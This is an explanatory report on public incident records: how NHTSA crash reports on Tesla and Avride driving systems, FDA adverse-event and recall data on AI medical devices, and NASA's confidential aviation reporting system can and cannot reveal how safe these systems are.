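Two months after winning protection for its driver-assistance crash narratives, Tesla published its robotaxi crash narratives. This weakens its claim that narratives are too valuable to release. It may also weaken its legal position, because the legal test depends on what Tesla customarily keeps private. Tesla could answer that running a small fleet with monitors on board is a different business from selling cars to millions of customers. But the public has at least as strong an interest in an explanation of crashes in customers' cars, some of which have been fatal.

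NHTSA could meet much of Tesla's concern with a narrower redaction that withholds the software version but publishes the narrative. A rival would then learn, for example, that low sun blinded a camera, but not which version had the fault. The public, however, could not see whether a later version fixed it. Tesla could still agree to this, because the ruling permits the agency to withhold narratives but does not forbid the company to release them.

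### Matching redacted records to known crashes

Journalists also learn about crashes in the redacted file by matching them to news reports. Lambert notes that Tesla's driver-assistance reports still show the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. He converts the time from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to local time, then looks for a news report of a fatal crash with the same place, vehicle and hour.

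To see why this works, suppose the invented crash on Alder Street happened in Dallas. The public file would omit the exact date, 14 March, but would give the time as 23:40 UTC, which is 6.40 pm in Dallas at that time of year. If a local newspaper reported that an Orrin Cabs taxi had hit a cyclist at about 6.40 one evening that March, few other crashes could fit that description.

Matching has revealed facts missing from the original news reports. Police in Clute, Texas, described one fatal Tesla crash as a medical episode. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, found a federal record that lists driver assistance as "verified engaged" at 104 mph. Both accounts may be true, because a driver can fall ill while the system is running. The public can't read the narrative that might explain how the car reached that speed.

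The same gap appears in other matched cases. A Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and its driver died. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the filing confirms driver assistance was engaged, but that Tesla withheld the details. In two more fatal crashes, Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with the system engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the reasons.

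Readers can easily mistake a report that a driver-assistance system was engaged for a finding that it was at fault. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). A reader who knew only that Autopilot had been running would probably have blamed it. Tesla's redactions leave readers open to the same mistake about its customers' crashes.

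The redactions therefore make a crash much harder to understand but do little to stop a determined reader from identifying it. This bears on the question of exact locations, which the court has not settled. After a fatal crash, the local press has often already named the people involved, so publishing the address would add little to what a neighbour could find. Survivors of less serious crashes that the press did not cover have more privacy to lose. NHTSA could publish precise locations for fatal crashes and only the city for the rest.

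Matching also brings back the bias of news-based databases. It works best for deaths that a local reporter covered, so the matched crashes are not a random sample of the 4,000 and can't show how often the system fails.

### Counts without miles

The order's largest gap is the lack of mileage data, without which nobody can calculate a crash rate from the number of reports. Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Tesla's cars send data to the company, which helps it detect crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate its driver-assistance system, but Consumer Reports notes that the company had not designed them to transmit crash data.

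Two invented companies show how far these gaps can mislead:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 10 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 50 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share of crashes the company hears about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 190 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 1 |

B's system crashes two and a half times as often as A's, but A has 19 times as many reports in total and nearly twice as many per mile. A fair comparison requires mileage, but mileage isn't enough when one company learns of nearly all its crashes and another learns of few.

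Tesla executives complain that the reporting order makes the company's safety record look worse than it is (MPR News, 2025). The complaint has some merit, because Tesla's 85% share of the reports may mostly reflect how much its customers use the systems and how well it detects crashes. The reports are still useful even if they don't support a fair ranking, because a regulator can investigate a repeated failure without knowing the overall crash rate. They helped NHTSA build the case for a recall of Autopilot, according to MPR News.

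Without official mileage data, companies are also free to choose their own comparisons. Tesla has its own data, and its finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than one driven by a human. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder collisions. Tesla also counted a crash only if the system had been active within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over ten seconds before impact because the car was driving badly, the crash would appear in the federal file but not in Tesla's statistics.

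The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles travelled, fleet sizes, road types and the data behind any public safety claim. Mileage would be the most useful addition and probably one of the easiest to collect, since companies that publish crash rates already have it, and California already collects it from companies testing self-driving cars. A company that chooses not to look for crashes can currently end up with a cleaner record. Consumer Reports proposes closing this detection gap by requiring any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance to look for crashes and report them.

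NHTSA rejected such changes when it asked for the 2026 extension, saying most of the proposals would notably alter the order's scope. According to the senators, the agency regards the reports as an early warning of defects and did not design them for comparing companies.

### Late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's delays in reporting crashes, according to *NHTSA Looking Into Tesla Crash Report Tardiness* (Capriel, 2025). Tesla had submitted many of its reports several months or more after the crashes. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 120 of them and asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash, why the report took so long, and whether customers had told the company about other crashes that it never reported.

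The letter mentions outages in Tesla's data systems and faulty communication modules in the cars as possible technical explanations. A report filed long after a crash doesn't necessarily break the rules, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash. If Tesla doesn't answer the letter fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

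The letter also cites the public's ability to obtain safety information as a reason prompt reports matter. This is in tension with NHTSA's position in the *Post* case, where the agency defended withholding narratives of the same kind of crash.

One fatal crash shows why reporting delays matter. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving crashed in poor visibility on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or fog has impaired the cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation based on this crash and three others. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes the agency eventually identified.

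The dates don't prove that filing the report led Tesla to start the update, since the same internal review may have prompted both. But NHTSA could not look for a pattern in crashes it didn't know about. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, to a more advanced stage.

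### From crash reports to a recall

Crash reports from the robotaxi developer Avride led to an investigation and then a recall. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the company reported a series of crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA watched video of each one. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects sticking out into the lane. On 6 May the agency opened an investigation. Its opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury.

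In late June NHTSA asked Avride for more information about the crashes and any similar events. The company re-examined the crashes together, along with records of near misses and times the system had disengaged. On 13 August its safety board concluded that the software could make a vehicle veer or change lanes without leaving enough room for nearby vehicles, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to intervene. Six days later Avride filed a recall, the formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, covering 223 vehicles.

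Avride had already fixed most of the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company released the main software updates between January and March and finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The only later change was an extra collision warning for the operator, which Avride planned to install in every car by the end of August. The investigation led Avride to examine the crashes as a group and to report publicly, as a defect, what it had until then treated as a series of software improvements.

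The public crash file made little difference to how the investigation began. NHTSA relied on the reports and on videos, and it could open the Tesla visibility case even though outsiders could not read Tesla's narratives. Publication matters more for checking the agency's work. NHTSA's opening document on Avride gives the report number for each report it used, so anyone can look up the narratives and judge whether they describe the same fault. The Tesla document also lists report numbers, but the narratives are usually redacted.

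That kind of check can reveal discrepancies. The opening document lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the same report, so the list covers 16 crashes. According to Avride's recall notice, NHTSA cited 21 incidents. Neither document explains the difference.

According to The Machine Record, Avride responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. The claim is plausible, given the updates Avride had installed, but readers of the federal crash file can't check it because the file contains no mileage.

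## Public records on AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes adverse event reports on medical devices, which form an incident database, and short summaries of the evidence behind each device's authorisation, which form a rough validation database. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company disclosed about testing a product with what happened after hospitals began to use it. NHTSA's crash file alone does not allow this comparison. By September 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Most belong to radiology, where software analyses or improves medical images.

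### Who files reports and what the public sees

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, under rules described in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, which means it must report many near misses. It usually has 30 days, or five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Doctors, patients and members of the public may file reports voluntarily.

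These reports went into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main contents of an entry: the names of the device and its manufacturer, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other), the dates, a short description of what happened, and the manufacturer's comments. The FDA removes trade secrets and details that would identify a patient. Hospitals keep separate internal incident reports, which are often legally privileged.

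In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single system for all the products it regulates, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Chen's (2026) guide for manufacturers, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, describes MAUDE as already replaced. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of $37 million. It promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, and expects this to reduce freedom-of-information requests.

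The duty to file reports did not change, but the reports should become easier to search. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), advice to manufacturers from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that MAUDE's search covered only the last decade and offered no charts, while AEMS has reports going back to 1986 and draws charts automatically. The firm expects patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers to run their own analyses, and warns companies that outsiders may take the data out of context.

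These reports can be misread. The FDA warns that they are unverified, that some are duplicates or incomplete, and that a report doesn't establish that the product caused the event. For example, a hospital can accurately report that a program marked a chest scan as clear and that the patient had lung cancer, without knowing whether the program missed a visible tumour. As with crash reports that lack mileage, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports because they don't include how many times doctors used the device.

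### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues made what they call the first systematic assessment of these reports for AI devices. They narrowed the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 to 823 cleared devices, which had 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports.

| Product | Malfunction | Injury | Death | All reports |
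|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux system that identifies microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Dario blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| All others | 310 | 39 | 0 | 349 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

The four largest product categories in the paper's breakdown account for 776 reports, or 82%, which doesn't support its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. The reports are still highly concentrated, but the two products with the most reports aren't necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting.

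The table's count of two deaths is misleading. In each case, a spouse told the manufacturer that a user of the glucose monitor had died. According to one report, the death was unrelated to the device. According to the other, the patient had many health problems and nothing pointed to the monitor. An injury report about HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, is also misleading. The patient received a false negative result and later needed urgent treatment, but HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Other malfunction reports describe users' mistakes, such as putting an expired cartridge of test strips into the glucose monitor.

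Anyone who only counted deaths in the "event type" field would have blamed the monitor for two, a mistake that reading the narratives would have prevented. Tesla's release of its robotaxi narratives corrected the same kind of mistake. This weakens the argument that companies need secrecy to protect them from misreading, because a chart of coded fields without the narratives puts them at greater risk of it.

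Many entries are too thin to support any conclusion. Babic and colleagues compared the AI reports with those for devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The gaps matter more for AI because a program that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients or scanners. But the comparison may reflect the two leading products more than the use of AI. People use the Dario monitor at home, and some refused to help the company troubleshoot or never answered its questions. When a company can't get information from a home user, it would probably leave the field blank whether or not the device contained AI.

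Even a complete report may have little to do with the algorithm. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events from six years of MAUDE data. Problems in acquiring the data the AI needed, such as a poor image, accounted for 82% of the events, and problems with the device itself, including its algorithm, for 11%. About 16% of the events involved harm to a patient, and problems with how people used the device were more common in those events than in the rest.

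Some AI failures would not appear in the reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it implied a 20% chance of no disease. But if the program gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. No single case proves this, so no doctor has a malfunction to report. The same is true of a program that is accurate on average but poor for older women. Detecting either fault requires results from many patients, including those for whom nothing went wrong.

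### Reports missing from the public file

For years the FDA also received reports that it didn't put in the public database. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, manufacturers could send summaries of certain events instead of individual reports. In 2019 the agency closed the programme and released millions of reports from the previous 20 years, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

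Withholding whole reports is worse for readers than redacting them. Tesla's redacted crash entries at least have a label showing that a narrative exists. A surgeon who searched MAUDE before 2019 could have found few reports about a device and reasonably concluded that it rarely failed, without any sign that the FDA held more reports.

Manufacturers can still group some malfunctions into summary reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting, including 37 of the 43 that had been recalled. Because one summary can cover several malfunctions, a count of reports may understate the number of malfunctions even when every report is public.

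Late filing also leaves the public record incomplete until the reports arrive. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs workers, describes a study of medical devices in general in which nearly a third of adverse event reports were late, many of them arriving in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the late reports. Its punctual reports had arrived steadily, but all its late ones came out in the month the company issued a recall, too late to warn anyone. Real-time publication can't fix late filing because it only shortens the delay after a company files.

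### What the FDA publishes about testing

The clearance summaries date from before a device goes on sale. Most AI devices reach the market through a pathway called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This doesn't necessarily require tests on patients. A new type of device must go through a more demanding process, either a "de novo" request or premarket approval. After a decision, the FDA posts a summary, which may describe the tests but does not include the medical images used in them.

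Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had gone through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. They looked for clinical performance studies, which evaluate how a device performs in a clinical setting.

| What the public documents show | Devices | Share |
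|---|---|---|
| Company reported a clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| Company stated that it had not done one | 218 | 24.1% |
| Documents did not specify | 180 | 19.9% |

Many of the 505 summaries omit information a hospital would most want. More than half (259) don't give the study's design. Another 193 describe retrospective studies, which use existing data. Only 41 describe prospective studies without randomisation, which follow patients from the start of the study, and 12 describe randomised trials, which compare groups formed by chance. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients the device correctly identifies, appears in 183 summaries, results by sex in 145, and results by age in 117.

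A hospital that mostly treats people over 70 might be choosing between two programs that find lung tumours. For three-quarters of the devices with a reported study, the FDA's documents do not show how the device performed in different age groups. The hospital could ask the manufacturer, but an outside researcher may lack a buyer's leverage.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that only 6.1% of summaries for devices cleared up to July 2023 reported safety risks. But it found published, peer-reviewed results for 39.4% of the devices, so researchers may have studied a device even if its summary doesn't mention safety risks.

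The same caution applies to the figures in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which examined every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. The paper linked only 34 of them to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of clinical studies. Twelve of the 34 had posted results, and three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, the paper linked three to registered trials.

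The count of 34 probably understates the number of prospective studies. The researchers found trials by following links in the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that a company left out of its summary or never registered. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective studies, including the randomised trials, among a smaller group of devices. The paper that counted 34 trials describes them all as prospective, although its table classes four as retrospective.

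Even if the count were several times higher, most devices would still lack a prospective study that the public can find. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Investors reward companies for clearance, insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve patients' health, and a trial costs money without a quick return. If they are right, publishing the summaries won't persuade many companies to run trials unless hospitals and insurers start refusing products with weak evidence.

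The evidence a company has when it seeks clearance can also be weaker than a buyer assumes. Accuracy on old scans, for example, doesn't show whether doctors will act on a correct warning or whether earlier diagnosis will help the patient. A hospital can reasonably buy a program to save radiologists' time without proof that it saves lives, but it needs to know which of these effects the company has tested.

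### Linking the evidence to recalls

Clearance summaries and recall records are both public, so researchers can check whether devices with less published evidence are recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the clearance summaries to sort them into three groups: no reported clinical validation, validation on retrospective data, and validation in a prospective trial.

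Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls. Each pairing of a device and a recall number counted as one recall, so one underlying problem could count more than once. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to 44. Devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the figure for all 510(k) devices.

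*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 5.8% of AI devices had a recall, a lower rate than for non-AI devices in the 510(k) pathway. Recalls of AI devices tend to come sooner, but this doesn't mean that the devices are more dangerous than others.

Lee and colleagues also estimated the odds of any recall, adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of the others would. The odds were 5.9 times as high for products of publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

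The US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" these numbers. That reply is weak because the department includes the FDA, which publishes the underlying records. The department could have repeated the match and explained any difference. But counts depend on the method and date. Windecker and colleagues used a list from three months earlier and found that 43 of 903 devices had a recall.

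To study what went wrong with those 903 devices after clearance, Ren and colleagues used MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. The unadjusted pattern looks much like Lee's.

| Type of device | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Documents did not specify | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
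| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in different groups, adjusting for more than 30 other factors. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of software alone (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices whose documents did not mention a clinical study had 1.39 times the hazard of those whose documents did, but the 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

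The result for missing study information is compatible with a large effect or with none. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing study information as one of the most significant factors. Their threshold was an 80% probability that the ratio exceeds 1, which is considerably looser than the usual 95%.

Adverse event reports also have limits as an early warning of recalls. Of the 43 devices with a recall, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice, though the search may have missed reports filed under other names. Of the other 21 devices, nine had reports coded "insufficient information", which is used when a report has too little detail to classify. Half of all AI devices with a report under that code had a recall, either before or after the report.

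### Does missing evidence cause recalls?

Lee and colleagues suggest that requiring prospective studies, or having clearances lapse without further data, may reduce the risks. This would follow if the lack of testing is why untested devices have more recalls. Given the hardware figures, another explanation is that physical products can break, overheat or leak in ways that software can't. Lee and colleagues do not list hardware among the factors they adjusted for.

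An invented example shows how hardware could produce the whole pattern. Assume that testing makes no difference, and that companies recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of those without:

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with hardware | 50 | 100 |
| Recalls among them (12%) | 6 | 12 |
| Software-only devices | 450 | 100 |
| Recalls among them (2%) | 9 | 2 |
| All devices | 500 | 200 |
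| All recalls | 15 (3%) | 14 (7%) |

The untested devices have more than twice the recall rate only because more of them contain hardware. A comparison of tested and untested devices within each type would show no difference in recall rate.

Ren's smaller estimate fits this explanation, but two features of the model could also have made it smaller than the true effect. The model shrinks weak associations towards zero to avoid mistaking noise for a finding when there are only 43 recalls and so many factors. It also adjusts for problems that people reported after clearance. If a company skips a study, its program may misread scans, radiologists may report the errors, and the company may then recall the program. Those reports are one way that missing evidence leads to a recall, so comparing devices with the same reported problems would hide some of the effect of skipping the study.

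The number of recalls depends not only on a device's quality but also on whether someone notices a fault and the company acts on it. Publicly traded companies may have more recalls because hospitals use their products more, or because they have larger departments looking for faults. Lee and colleagues suspect pressure from investors to launch quickly, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Lee's count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. Avride fixed most of its driving software before it filed a recall, and a medical software company might likewise correct a program without filing one, which would make software look safer than hardware.

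Finally, both papers classify devices by what the public documents show. A company may have run a good study and left it out of those documents, and the peer-reviewed results for 39.4% of devices suggest that some did. The association may therefore partly reflect companies that are careless with both paperwork and products, whose devices would be no safer if they published a study.

The evidence supports treating a missing study as a warning sign, but it does not show that adding one would prevent a particular share of recalls. A better test would compare recall rates among software-only products that do the same job, using data on how often hospitals use each, or compare recall rates before and after a rule requiring companies to run studies. The case for publishing test results is stronger than the causal claim, because hospitals need to know whether a program works for their patients even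 if it is never recalled.

### Journalists and the event reports

In February 2026, Reuters used the FDA's reports to investigate AI in surgery and diagnosis. Tuoi Tre News carried the article, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The article's main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The company Acclarent announced the addition of AI in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale.

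The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury involving TruDi before the change, and received at least 100 reports afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link.

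Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year. Integra is right that this doesn't prove the AI was at fault. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and doctors may have become more willing to report problems with it. But the company is better placed than anyone to test these explanations, since it should know how many systems it has sold and which software they run. If operations rose tenfold, the number of reports per operation hardly changed, but if operations only doubled, it rose more than fourfold and the change in software would need a closer look.

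Reuters also searched a federal database of payments to doctors and found that the surgeon in both stroke cases had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024. Neither the payments nor the event reports establish what happened in the operating room, and a court order restricts access to the evidence that might establish it. Integra told Reuters that the surgeon is no longer a TruDi consultant.

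Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. This share does not measure how often AI fails, because some of the 115 may concern ordinary software, and a report that never mentions software may still describe an error by the AI.

Sixteen reports claimed that heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It said some of the others involved the display of data, and that no patient was harmed. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report "does not indicate any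 safety issue".

Medtronic's review may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it. Reuters used public reports to ask about 16 specific episodes, and Medtronic answered from data that only it held. The company could let an independent cardiologist examine the heart recordings, with names removed, and publish a one-line finding for each. Those findings would be more convincing than the company's own total and would reveal little about the algorithm.

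Outside scrutiny may also matter more now. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA unit that assessed AI for medical imaging had lost their jobs or left since early 2025, and that the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product, and that it is still recruiting.

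### Model cards for hospitals

Babic and colleagues support a simpler form of disclosure, a "nutrition label" for each product. This label, usually called a model card, is a short, standard description of what a model is for, what data its developer used and how well it performed. If a card shows that a company tested a program only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a hospital in another state can see that it should run its own tests before relying on the program for older women.

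Babic and colleagues noted in May 2025 that the health department's office for health information technology had recently finalised a rule requiring such cards for predictive tools in certified health record software, which is outside the FDA's device system. They suggest that the FDA do the same for AI devices. One tool that needs such a card is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients, according to research that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite.

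The Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, keeps a voluntary public registry of model cards. Unlike cards that only customers can read, public cards let researchers compare products and let hospitals rule one out before contacting the seller. But companies with poor results have little reason to volunteer. A product's absence is also hard to interpret, because its maker might not have heard of the registry. A blank entry in a compulsory register would be more informative, as the FDA's 180 unspecified studies are.

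A card also describes past tests. Babic and colleagues point out that it can include a warning that performance may decline when patients or conditions change, but can't show that it has declined. They propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates whenever training data or conditions of use change significantly, and check performance across groups of patients. This would help with faults that single reports can't reveal, such as the one in the program that reports an 80% chance of disease for everybody.

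The FDA has begun to look for ways to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety non-profit ECRI, announced that it had an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating these devices in everyday use. He gave no timetable. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and that its existing network for reporting device problems has started to receive reports about AI.

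Such a programme could supply the number of patients on whom doctors used each device, a figure that every study of the event reports has lacked. If the FDA published it alongside the reports in AEMS, an outsider could tell whether TruDi's 100 reports came from a thousand operations or a hundred thousand.

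## Confidential reporting in aviation and health care

Most American reports on car crashes and medical devices come from companies that are legally required to file them. A legal requirement works less well when the only person who knows about a failure is the one who made the mistake, such as a pilot who misheard an instruction but landed safely. An American aviation reporting program promises these people confidentiality and publishes many of their accounts without names.

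The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss might have prevented. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

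The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. The agency promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them, but pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked NASA to take over because of this distrust. NASA, which had no power to punish anyone in aviation, opened its system on 15 April 1976.

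### From a pilot's form to the public database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one such report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, he flew through a corner of controlled airspace. The controller had told him to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the incident, though it had no consequences.

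FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's own descriptions set out what happens to a report like his:

1. The reporter describes the event on paper or online. A separate identification strip holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards.
3. Analysts study it and may telephone the reporter with questions. They include retired controllers and both active and retired pilots, but NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
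4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Staff delete the names of people and companies, along with anything else that might identify them, and add codes describing what happened and why.
6. The most useful reports go into a public database, where anyone can search the narratives and download up to 10,000 records at a time.

The receipt matters if the FAA hears about the violation from somebody else. If the controller in California had reported Accascina, the FAA could have found that he broke the rules. But it would not have fined him or suspended his licence if he met four conditions. The violation had to be inadvertent. It could not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that he was unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. He also had to show that he had sent the report within ten days of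 the violation, or of the day he should have noticed it.

Reynard, who directed the system, distinguished this waiver from the promise that the FAA will never use the report itself as evidence. He thought a reporting system could survive without the waiver but not without the promise. In 1979, after a dispute over whether the waiver should exist, the FAA narrowed it but did not change the promise.

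Neither protection covers reports of accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never otherwise breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### Europe makes reporting compulsory

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 is meant to encourage the same candour when reporting is mandatory. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report certain events that pose a significant risk, and can report others voluntarily.

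| | American system (ASRS) | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Yes, for listed staff and events |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours |
| First recipient | NASA | Usually the employer, which passes the report to the national authority |
| Names | NASA returns them | Authorities leave them out of their databases |
| What the public sees | A searchable database of de-identified accounts | Yearly summaries, and anonymised reports if a country chooses to publish them |

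European governments may not take action over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk are not protected. Employers also may not punish staff for reporting. But if a European regulator learns of the breach from another source, such as radar, the rule no longer protects the pilot from the regulator, whereas the American waiver is meant for that case.

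The European rule is probably better at getting serious events reported, but the American system gives outsiders more to read. A researcher studying misheard clearances can search the NASA database, which has thousands of reports in pilots' own words. In Europe, she would mostly have to rely on what each authority chose to summarise.

### Does confidentiality work?

The FAA's failed first attempt is good evidence that reporters care who receives their accounts, because the promises barely changed when NASA took over. It is only one case, though, and Reynard had an interest in his own system's success. The system had received more than 297,000 reports by about 1995 and more than 2.3 million by April 2026. Some of that growth may come from increased air traffic and online forms.

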